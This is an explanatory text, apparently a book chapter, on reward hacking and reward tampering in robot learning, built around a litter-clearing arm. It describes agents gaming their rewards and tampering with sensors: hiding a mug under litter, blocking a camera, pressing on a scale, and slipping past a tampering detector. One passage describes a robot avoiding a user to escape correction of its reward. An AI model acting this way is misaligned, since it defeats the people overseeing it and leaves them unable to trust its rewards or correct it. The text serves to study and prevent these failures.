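The simplest remedy is another camera. A rater who could see behind the bin would notice a wrapper hidden there, and hiding it would earn −2. Extra cameras shrink the blind spot, but they don't show how much force the robot uses, and they can leave other places out of sight. The designers also have to guess where to point them.

Physical inspection reveals more, because a person at the table can look behind the bin, pick up the mug to check for cracks or tug on a memory card. It may add little work on real robots, since someone often has to reset the scene anyway. People already did this for every episode in the 96-robot fleet.

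The person may not have to inspect every attempt. In the wrapper example, suppose the training reward is the true worth for inspected attempts and the rater's valuation for the rest. If the person inspects a random share q of attempts, hiding the wrapper earns 8.8 − 10.8q on average and trying to bin it earns 6.16 + 0.84q, so binning becomes the better policy once q passes about 23%. That threshold depends on the example's numbers, and the method works only if the arm can't tell which attempts the person will inspect. Inspection also shows only the final state, so the rater still needs the video to see whether the arm hit something along the way.

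Lang and colleagues suggest a similar mix of full views, which take more resources, and partial views, which take fewer. However, they tested a different remedy, in which the learning algorithm takes the rater's beliefs into account. In four versions of the software examples with a simulated rater, standard training never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

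The wrapper example has the same gap. Even with a perfect model of the rater, one can infer from the choices only that 0.9 times the worth of a binned wrapper plus 0.1 times the worth of a hidden one equals 8.8. The true values of 10 and −2 fit this equation, but so do 8 and 16, which would make hiding the better result. The adjustment can work when the feedback determines the values, and Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the model of the rater then cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Someone still has to build that model, and raters' beliefs can differ.

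## Combining automated scores with human judgement

A scale and a person tend to miss different things, so a team may want to use both. The team then needs a rule for combining the two scores into one reward, and that rule can determine whether the litter arm learns to leave the mug alone.

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. When the arm clears the litter carefully and leaves the mug where it is, the scale gives 0.8 and the rater gives 0.9. When the arm throws the mug away as well, the scale gives 1.0 and the rater gives 0.1.

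### Weighted sums

The simplest rule gives the scale a weight w between 0 and 1 and the rater the rest:

R = w × (scale's score) + (1 − w) × (rater's score)

Careful clearing earns 0.9 − 0.1w and throwing the mug in the bin earns 0.1 + 0.9w, where w is the weight given to the scale's score. The two rewards are equal at w = 0.8. If w is any higher, training would teach the arm to throw the mug away.

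The threshold is 0.8 because the rater's scores for the two behaviours differ by 0.8 and the scale's by 0.2, and 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A lenient rater who gave the mug episode 0.5 would lower the threshold to about 0.67. A score without an upper limit is more dangerous. If the scale's score kept rising with the object's weight, and a heavy object scored 5 from the scale and 0.1 from the rater, the threshold would drop to 0.16. Hiding the scoring weights from the policy wouldn't change any of these totals.

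### Products, minimums and constraints

If the team multiplies the scores instead, careful clearing earns 0.72 and binning the mug earns 0.10. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 0.8 and 0.1. Both rules stop the arm from offsetting a very bad score on one measure with a slightly better score on the other. Taking the minimum prevents all such trading, but multiplying still allows some. If the scale score were uncapped, an object scoring above 7.2 on the scale would beat careful clearing even if the rater gave 0.1.

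The drawback is that a policy learns less from each improvement. Early in training, the rater might give most episodes 0.1. If the arm then raised its scale score from 0.2 to 0.4, an equally weighted sum would rise by 0.1, the product by only 0.02, and the minimum not at all.

Under a hard constraint, the arm maximises the scale's score, but only episodes that the rater scores at 0.5 or more count. This rejects the mug episode and keeps careful clearing. Any cut-off above 0.1 and up to 0.9 would do the same, so the team doesn't need to choose it precisely here, though choosing a cut-off is generally harder. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

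It also matters whether the constraint applies to every episode or to the average. Suppose the rater's average score must be at least 0.5. An arm that binned the mug in half of its episodes would average 0.5 from the rater and 0.9 from the scale, which is higher than the 0.8 it would get from the scale by always clearing carefully.

### The mug under the litter

Suppose the arm heaps wrappers over the mug and drops the whole pile into the bin. The scale gives 1.0. The rater doesn't see the mug go in or notice that it's missing, and gives 0.9.

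| Rule | Careful clearing | Mug binned in view | Mug hidden under litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Scale's score, if the rater gives at least 0.5 | 0.80 | Rejected | 1.00 |

Hiding the mug earns more than careful clearing under every rule in the table, and no cleverer formula of the same kind would help. Write f(scale, rater) for the combined reward. If f increases whenever either score increases, then

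f(1.0, 0.9) > f(0.8, 0.9)

because the rater's score is the same on both sides and the scale's score is higher on the left. A rule that ignored the scale could manage a tie, but that is the best any rule can do if it never lowers the reward when a score rises.

A team could reverse the order by making the reward fall when the bin is too heavy. For instance, if it knew that the wrappers on the table weighed about 200 grams, it could reject any episode that added 500 grams to the bin. That would catch the mug, but only because the team had added the expected weight as new information, since the two scores alone don't show that the hidden mug is worse.

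### Potential-based shaping

Another option is to let the rater alone decide what counts as a good episode and use the scale only to speed up learning. The rater gives one score at the end, whereas the scale can give a small reward as each wrapper lands. But the arm may learn to collect these extra rewards without producing a good episode, as the boat did in CoastRunners.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides by Klassen (2016), explains the problem with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can score more by never reaching the goal. In a real experiment from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm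 rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

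F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, the bicycle would gain 3 points for a step forward and lose 3 for a step back, so going round in circles would only cost it the usual point per step.

The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. Over an episode of T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

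Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state is fixed before the policy does anything, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the policies keep their order. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore also stays nearly optimal.

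For the litter arm, the potential could be the scale's score so far. With no discounting, careful clearing would gain 0.8 as the wrappers landed and lose it at the end, leaving the rater's 0.9. Binning the mug in view would gain 1.0 and lose it at the end, leaving the rater's 0.1. The final subtraction is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, the totals would be the sums of the two scores, 1.7 and 1.1, and hiding the mug would again score highest, with 1.9.

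Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential can shorten training considerably and a bad one can lengthen it, but neither changes which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward of another form may change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

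Shaping protects the arm from the scale's errors but not from the rater's. Hiding the mug earns 0.9 in total, the same as careful clearing, so the reward doesn't favor either.

### Random inspections

A person who empties the bin will find the mug whatever the video showed. Suppose the scale's score is the reward, and someone inspects a random fraction q of the episodes. If the inspector finds the mug, the episode loses P points. Hiding the mug gains 0.2 over careful clearing and loses qP on average, so careful clearing is better when

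qP > 0.2

If the person inspects 5% of episodes, P has to be more than 4. A training run of 5,000 episodes would then need about 250 inspections. The 5% rate is far below the 23% needed in the earlier wrapper example, where a caught arm faced no extra penalty.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Let d be the chance that an inspection of a mug episode finds the mug, and f the chance that an inspection of a careful episode wrongly reports one. Hiding the mug now earns 1.0 − qdP and careful clearing earns 0.8 − qfP, so the condition becomes

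qP(d − f) > 0.2

With d at 80%, f at 5% and 5% of episodes inspected, the penalty P must be above 5.3. If the inspector were as likely to accuse a careful arm as a guilty one, no penalty would be large enough.

False accusations cause another problem, which grows with the penalty. With a penalty of 6, hiding the mug earns 0.76 and careful clearing earns 0.785. An overcautious arm might leave the wrappers nearest the mug on the table, avoid any accusation and score 0.79. Training would favour the overcautious arm, although the team wants careful clearing.

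Large, rare penalties are also difficult to learn from. With the numbers above, an arm that hides the mug is penalised in 4% of episodes, so there is a 44% chance that 20 such episodes in a row bring no penalty. If the policy updates after every 20 episodes, many updates would push it towards hiding the mug. Some training software also clips rewards to a fixed range. If the lower limit were −1, a caught arm could lose only 2 points, however large the nominal penalty. Even a perfect inspector would then have to check more than 10% of episodes.

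### Inverse reward design

Each rule so far produces a single number that the learning algorithm treats as correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. This evidence is good for the situations the designer had in mind and weak for all others.

Their method describes each behaviour by a list of features, such as the number of wrappers binned, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Given the designer's reward, the probability that the true weights are w is

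P(w | designer's reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before seeing the designer's reward. φ lists the average feature values a robot would produce in the training environment by following the designer's reward, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β measures how competent the designer is assumed to be. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer might have written, so that weights don't look likely merely because they make every behaviour look good.

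Suppose the litter arm's training table never had a mug on it. The feature "mugs binned" is then zero for every behaviour in training, so its weight has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If weights from −5 to 5 were equally plausible before training, they remain so afterwards. An arm that averaged over them would be indifferent to the mug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible weights and choose the behaviour that does best under the worst of them. Binning the mug could be worth as little as −5 and leaving it is worth 0, so the arm leaves it.

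"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target and stay off the grass. The training maps contained dirt and grass, but 5% of each test map was lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that followed the designer's reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot that followed the reward literally headed for the lava when it was closer, while the one that used inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognised.

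This second version resembles the case of the scale and the rater. If the only plausible rewards were "trust the scale" and "trust the rater", planning for the worst case would be the same as the minimum rule, so it would also reward hiding the mug, because the two scores agree about it. To avoid that, the arm would need some other feature that looks unfamiliar when a mug is in the pile.

The team also tried a harder test with no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still worked fairly well when the designer's reward used the raw measurements directly. When the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier often mistook a lava square for the target. This is discouraging for robotics, where many rewards come from classifiers.

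Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero. If the feature were "mugs on the table" instead of "mugs binned", leaving the mug could be worth −5 and binning it 0, so the cautious arm would throw it away. Measuring each feature relative to the starting state solves this. But in Lavaland the best reference was the average feature values from training, which would fail here because the training table had no mugs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference to vary with the situation. They also acknowledge that their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold, and think asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

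A more basic limit is the assumption, restated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that the designer's reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. This assumption fits the case of a mug that first appears after training, but not that of Robometer, which was already rewarding the wrong drawer during training.

### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

A newer approach starts from a reference policy whose behaviour the team already understands, and needs no list of features that might matter. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally, but the correlation can break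 down once a policy optimises speed. They call it reward hacking when the new policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Their remedy, ORPO, subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy's states and actions diverge from the reference policy's.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They found a formula for that worst case:

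r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is how far the new policy's average proxy reward exceeds the reference policy's, in standard deviations. χ² measures how much the two policies' states and actions differ, and is 0 if they are identical.

If the correlation r is 0.6, then √(1 − r²) is 0.8. A policy that stays close to the reference policy might have m = 1 and χ² = 1.25, which gives a worst case of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A more ambitious policy with m = 2 and χ² = 8 has a worst case of 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. It earns twice as much extra proxy reward, but its behaviour is so far from the reference policy's that the proxy is no longer good evidence of true reward. Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least the worst-case amount, provided that r is correct and the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does.

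They compared this method, called Max-Min, with ORPO on five simulated tasks, none of which involves a robot. In the table, 0 is the reference policy's score, and higher scores are better.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
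| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model training | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO on all five tasks but a lower true reward on three. The team chose r for Max-Min by its worst-case score and ORPO's setting by its true reward, which nobody could know in practice, so the comparison favors each method on a different measure. Some of Max-Min's advantage comes from estimating the difference between policies more accurately. When ORPO used the same estimator on the tomato task, its worst case was −1.09, better than Max-Min's.

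Max-Min's worst-case figures are all negative, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement on any task. The true rewards still improved on all five, which suggests that the worst plausible reward is much harsher than the real one. On pandemic response, ORPO ended up below the reference policy and Max-Min didn't, which is the best evidence in the table that the extra caution can help.

Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out the strangest worst cases. It scored 16.46 on traffic, close to ORPO, and 3.65 on pandemic response, more than either method in the table. Its worst case was above zero on both tasks when calculated with the features used in training, but below zero on both when calculated with the features of the true reward, some of which were not used in training. Being less cautious helps this version as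 long as someone has listed the right features.

Max-Min's results depend heavily on the choice of r. On traffic control, it beat the reference policy at r = 0.3 and 0.4 but did worse at the other seven values between 0.1 and 0.9. Picking the value with the best worst-case score led to 0.3, without using the true reward. Liu and colleagues also suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of behaviour and calculating its correlation with the proxy. For the litter arm, the person who empties the bin could provide these measurements, so the same inspections could supply both penalties and an estimate of r.

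Penalizing departures from a reference policy is the only approach here, apart from inspection, that could discourage hiding the mug even though both scorers approve of it. If the reference policy never touches mugs, an arm that heaps litter over them incurs a penalty for behaving differently. But the penalty offers less protection when the reference policy already misbehaves. CriticHack's starting policy already opened the wrong drawer fairly often, so doing it more would have counted as only a moderate departure.

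### Reward code written by language models

A team can also have a language model write the reward, with people correcting the result. Eureka, published in 2023 and the best-known early system of this kind, gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task. GPT-4 then wrote several candidate reward functions as short programs. Eureka trained a policy in simulation with each candidate, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. A person could also watch the trained robot and describe what should change, and GPT-4 would revise the code.

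Park (2025), in *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots*, ran Eureka for five rounds on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow commands. Park compared Eureka's designs with human designs, scoring the robot's behaviour separately from the rewards GPT-4 wrote. The score, exp(−distance from the command), is 1 when the robot matches the command exactly. Park also asked the system to design other parts of the training environment, but GPT-4 failed to produce working code in some tests. Park argues that automation has focused too narrowly on rewards, since people also hand-design what the robot observes, which actions it can take and when an episode ends.

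In a simulator, reward code can use information that is unavailable from the scale or the rater. If a person noticed that the mug had gone missing, they could ask for a program that subtracts 1 when the mug moves more than 5 cm. The robot would keep its reward for careful clearing and be penalized for both ways of binning the mug, including the hidden one. The 5 cm limit needs checking against recorded successes, because a similar rule with a 1 mm limit in the drawer experiment denied reward to almost every success. On real hardware, the program would need a sensor that tracks the mug.

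Someone also has to notice the fault before the language model can fix it. Eureka searched for reward code that scored well on a human-supplied measure of success, so the search wasn't set up to correct mistakes in that measure. ENPIRE, from 2026, doesn't let its coding agents modify the reward, so the people who run the system have to make any corrections.

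## Keeping the robot from tampering with its reward

ENPIRE keeps its coding agents from editing the reward, but the reward code is only one stage of a longer process. For the litter arm, that process starts with objects on a table and ends with a change to the policy, and the arm could interfere at several points in between.

### From the table to the update

When the arm drops a wrapper into the bin, the scale turns the extra weight into an electrical signal. A cable carries the signal to a computer, where a program converts it into a score. The computer stores the score with the record of the episode, and the learning algorithm later uses that record to update the policy. If a person also scores the episode, that second score depends on a camera and the person's judgement.

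| Stage | How the robot could interfere | Separation that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Arrange objects so that they look or weigh right | None, because the arm has to move these objects |
| Sensor | Press on the scale or cover the camera | Mount the sensor out of reach, or read it after the arm has withdrawn |
| Cable or network | Pull out the cable or send false readings | Run the cable outside the cell and reject unsigned readings |
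| Human rater | Block the rater's view | Add a view that the arm can't block, or inspect the result by hand |
| Scoring program | Change the code or the data that trains a reward model | Run it on a computer that the robot's software can't write to |
| Stored score and update | Overwrite the record | Give only the scoring program permission to write scores |

The last two rows matter mainly for robots whose software has wider access, because an arm that can only move its gripper cannot edit a file on a computer in another room. Everitt and colleagues imagine a robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and supplies its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. Simulators can also let a learner change its score in unintended ways. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which a learner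 could in principle use to set its own score.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the size of a robot's actions affects how easily it tampers with its reward by accident. A policy that chooses among commands such as "move that object" might unplug a cable in one step, while one that outputs small gripper movements would need a long and specific sequence to do so.

A team can also train the policy only on recordings made beforehand, so nothing the policy does can change their scores. That protection ends once the team collects new attempts between rounds of training, as RECAP does.

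### Blocking the camera

*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a robot that gains by blocking a camera. The robot pushes blocks around a grid with a hole in one corner, and its designers want exactly one block in the hole. It earns a reward of 1 at the end if the task is complete, minus a tiny penalty ε for each step. A camera looks along the bottom row and turns the robot off when it sees a block in the hole. The camera limits what the robot can do to earn the reward but doesn't produce the reward itself.

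The flaw is that the reward is unreliable. Each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of triggering it, so with n blocks the chance is

1 − 0.01ⁿ

One block gives a reward of 0.99 and two give 0.9999. The robot can get the extra reward by using one block to obstruct the camera's view, putting the others in the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first block.

The writer Gwern Branwen describes a working version in *DQN agent in toy control problem*. The robot starts in the top right corner of a grid of five rows and seven columns. A block sits directly below it, and the hole is at the bottom of the same column, so three moves down complete the task. Eleven moves are enough to get two blocks in:

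1. Down twice, which brings the first block to just above the hole.
2. Left and down, which pushes a second block into the camera's line of sight.
3. Up, right and down, which drops the first block into the hole unseen.
4. Left twice, down and right, which pushes the second block in.

Branwen's version also changes the reward and has no penalty for steps. Each block earns a separate reward of 1 with a probability of 0.8, so one block earns 0.8 on average and two earn 1.6. Under Armstrong's rule, the second block adds only 0.0099, so the eight extra moves would increase the total reward only if the penalty per move, ε, were below about 0.0012. Small changes to the rules can remove the incentive to misbehave. A commenter on a later version of the model recalls trying to make a demo misbehave and finding that the intended behaviour was already the best strategy.

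Branwen's robot can learn to block the camera without planning to deceive anyone or knowing what the camera does. It learns by a form of Q-learning, which uses only positions, moves and rewards to estimate how much reward will follow each move in each situation. Early in training, its moves are random. If it picked each direction equally often, it would make the first seven of the eleven moves about once in 16,000 episodes, and many other routes also work. When a block goes in unseen, the episode continues and more reward can follow, so the estimate for that move rises. The estimates for the moves that led there also rise, including the one that blocked the camera.

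Branwen reports that the robot seemed to push a block in within 3,000 actions, and that by 30,000 it seemed to put one in the bottom row first. *AI Risk Demos*, also on Branwen's site, gives the learning time as perhaps 100,000 trials. These figures are impressions from watching the robot and aren't based on measured success rates.

A robot that plans ahead can work out the trick rather than find it by accident. For *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, Armstrong calculated the best moves for different depths of planning. At depth 6, the robot put one box in the hole and the camera turned it off. At depth 17, it blocked the camera and put two boxes in, and at depth 20 it put them all in. Anyone who tested only the shallower planners would have missed the problem. *AI Risk Demos* adds that a planner with a good model of its surroundings might use the exploit without ever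 having experimented with it, so watching for early attempts might give no warning.

One commenter on Armstrong's original post suggests ending the episode whenever something blocks the camera's view. On Branwen's grid, the robot's fourth move would then end the episode with no reward. The rule would also end legitimate attempts that push a block along the bottom row. And it works only if the system can detect a blocked view, which the people rating the simulated gripper in 2017 failed to do.

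### Observed and true reward

In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proposed a general model of false rewards. Every state s has a true reward R(s), but the learner receives an observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s describes how that state distorts the reward. Their example is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C_s turns any true reward into 1. Where the sensor works, C_s changes nothing. The model covers gaming as well as tampering, because it only compares the two rewards and ignores what caused the difference.

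Without further assumptions, no learning method can solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy's regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than a policy chosen with full knowledge from the start. If any true reward and any distortion are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst possible regret. The shower robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might be the false one, since the rewards it has observed fit a false cake reward as well as a false shower reward.

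The designers therefore have to supply some information about which states have corrupt rewards. They might know that certain states are safe, such as those in a well-checked laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even this may not be enough for a learner that knows about corruption and tries to allow for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it gets no evidence from other states that the reward is inflated.

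Feedback from elsewhere can contradict it. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the feedback the robot receives there. The robot observes 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Where the feedback comes from | Observed in A | Observed in B | Possible true rewards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports only on itself | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
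| Each state reports on both | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

In the first row, B could be corrupt and really worth 0, or A could be corrupt and really worth 1. In the second row, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

More generally, the robot can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state from a safe state, or from more than 2q states. With 2q + 1 reports, at most q are false, so the majority is right.

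A scale reading taken while the litter arm leans on the bin is corrupt, but one taken after the arm has parked may not be. If the arm has broken the scale, the later reading is wrong too. A person who empties the bin onto a bench and counts the wrappers gives feedback that depends on neither the arm's position nor the scale. The guarantee still assumes that this feedback is correct. If the person wrongly believes that the mug is rubbish, asking again from another state won't correct the mistake.

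When independent feedback isn't available, the paper suggests choosing at random among the options with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. In a small grid test, some tiles had a true reward of 0.9, while a corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. The randomised method averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its setting, with large differences between runs. The method relies on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, which is hard to guarantee for a robot that can approach its sensors from many directions.

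### Diagrams of tampering incentives

The 2021 revision of Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering analyses the problem with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Changing something can help the robot earn reward only if a chain of arrows runs from the robot's action, through that thing, to the reward. For the litter arm, one chain is

action → contents of the bin → scale reading → reward

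and another is

action → calibration of the scale → scale reading → reward

The designers want the arm to earn reward only through the first chain. If they can remove an arrow from the second chain, the arm has no incentive to change the calibration. The presence of a chain shows only that such an incentive is possible.

The diagrams separate tampering with the reward function, such as editing the scoring code, from tampering with its input, such as covering the camera. To prevent the first kind, the paper develops an earlier proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the robot judges future plans by its current reward function. Write Θ₁ for the reward function installed now and Θₜ for the one installed at step t. A standard planner maximises

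R(s₁; Θ₁) + R(s₂; Θ₂) + R(s₃; Θ₃) + …

whereas a planner that follows the proposal maximises

R(s₁; Θ₁) + R(s₂; Θ₁) + R(s₃; Θ₁) + …

Suppose the arm can bin one wrapper per step for ten steps, at 1 point each. It could instead spend the first step changing the code so that each wrapper earns 100 points. Under the standard sum, tampering earns 900 points and leaving the code alone earns 10. Under the current function, tampering earns only 9 because the arm loses a step.

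Judging plans this way can create a different problem, because people sometimes need to correct the reward function. In one of the paper's examples, a robot in a grid should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. The function gets corrected if the robot passes the user. A planner that foresees the effect of the correction avoids the user, since a corrected robot would stop collecting rocks. The paper's solution is a planner that ignores future changes and plans as though the current function would always control its actions. That robot has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects the diamonds.

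This result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the robot's actions. If people could read the function and treated the robot differently because of it, the robot might gain by changing it. The method also needs a planner that predicts future states and scores them, but robots trained like those in HIL-SERL learn from recorded rewards without planning ahead this way.

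The proposal also doesn't protect the input. If the arm tapes a picture of a clean table over the camera, the current reward function will give the picture a high score. The paper suggests scoring the planner's internal estimate of the scene instead of the camera image, but the reward function then has to interpret that estimate correctly. The results are theoretical, illustrated with small grids, and the paper leaves practical algorithms to later work. It argues for removing the incentive to tamper because isolating or encrypting the reward process is, in its view, unlikely to hold against ever more capable systems.

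If a reward model keeps learning from human feedback while the robot trains, the robot could also tamper with its reward by influencing that feedback. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who will adopt whatever career either parent recommends. The mother always recommends banking, which earns 10 points, and the father always recommends medicine, which earns 1. The child can pick the easier goal by asking the mother. Similarly, a robot with one strict rater and one lenient one could steer towards the lenient one if its actions affected who scored it.

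Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the robot's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it learns. They show that a robot can sometimes still tamper with such a process. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the average stays the same. But after the swap, the program earns reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. A stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", rules this out by requiring the learned reward to depend only on facts about the environment.

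### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies the idea of getting feedback from elsewhere to individual actions. Its method uses approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be in the current situation, including its later effects. Since the rating already covers later effects, the algorithm sets the discount factor to zero and only has to find the action with the highest approval at each step.

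An ordinary approval method asks about the action the robot takes. If that action tampers with the feedback, it inflates its own rating. Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The robot carries out one, a, and the supervisor rates the other, k. The update is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and d is the feedback. The last term is the direction that makes the rated action k more likely in state s. The action the robot carried out doesn't appear in the formula.

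Suppose the litter arm can drop a wrapper into the bin, which has an approval of 1, or press on the scale, which has an approval of 0. Pressing adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the policy does each half the time, the average feedback is

| Action rated | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the wrapper | 1 | 6 |
| Press on the scale | 10 | 5 |

With decoupling, pressing raises both ratings by 5 on average, so dropping the wrapper keeps its lead of 1. In general, the feedback is the true approval plus an error c that depends on the action taken. Because the two actions are independent, the error adds

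E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

to the average update. The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. The error still adds noise. In the example, a difference of 1 has to show through random jumps of 10, so the policy may need many more ratings.

The team tested the method in REALab, where two movable blocks store the feedback. Moving one block falsifies the feedback for a single step, and moving the other falsifies it from then on. The agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each and open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the stored and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. Each figure averages two training runs.

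| Training method | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering penalty | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26 | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12 | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18 | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6 | 13.7 |
| Protected rewards | 6 | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version, which uses the update above, tampered no more often than an agent whose rewards were out of reach. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably came from bumping into them. Most of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from approval alone. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk over to the blocks, and the approval agents tampered only when the blocks were along their route. Decoupling removed most of the remaining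 tampering.

The penalty failed even though its detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. During training, the new agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a team could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished policy. The detector would then be a held-out measure, provided the team didn't keep retraining until a policy passed.

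### When the two actions are not independent enough

The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback for every query by the same amount. This assumption fails if an action raises the ratings only for queries about itself. Suppose pressing on the scale adds 10 to the supervisor's rating of pressing but nothing to the rating of dropping. If the policy presses with probability p, pressing gets an average rating of 10p and dropping gets 1. Training then favours pressing if p is above 10% and dropping if p is below 10%.

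Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings and suspect that it doesn't hold exactly even in REALab. They suggest the method could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, as in the example, but they leave the proof to later work.

The experiments also used a better supervisor than a real team would have. The approval came from a network trained on protected rewards, which a team wouldn't have if it couldn't protect its reward. Training took about 100 million steps, which would take a real arm almost four months at ten movements a second. A person couldn't rate them all, and would find it hard to judge even a single motor command. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger choices, such as where the robot should go next. Even then, the person has to imagine the result of the choice they're rating, because the robot usually made a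 different one.

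## Why a policy can exploit a reward it cannot see

Locking the scoring computer away keeps a robot from altering its reward. A team might also try to keep the robot from finding out about the reward, hoping that it can't exploit what it can't see. For the litter arm, the team could hide

- the value, such as a score of 0.85 for the last episode
- the rule, such as "more weight in the bin earns more"
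- the weights on the criteria, such as half for the scale and half for the rater
- the reasons for a score, such as the rater's remark that a mug went into the bin

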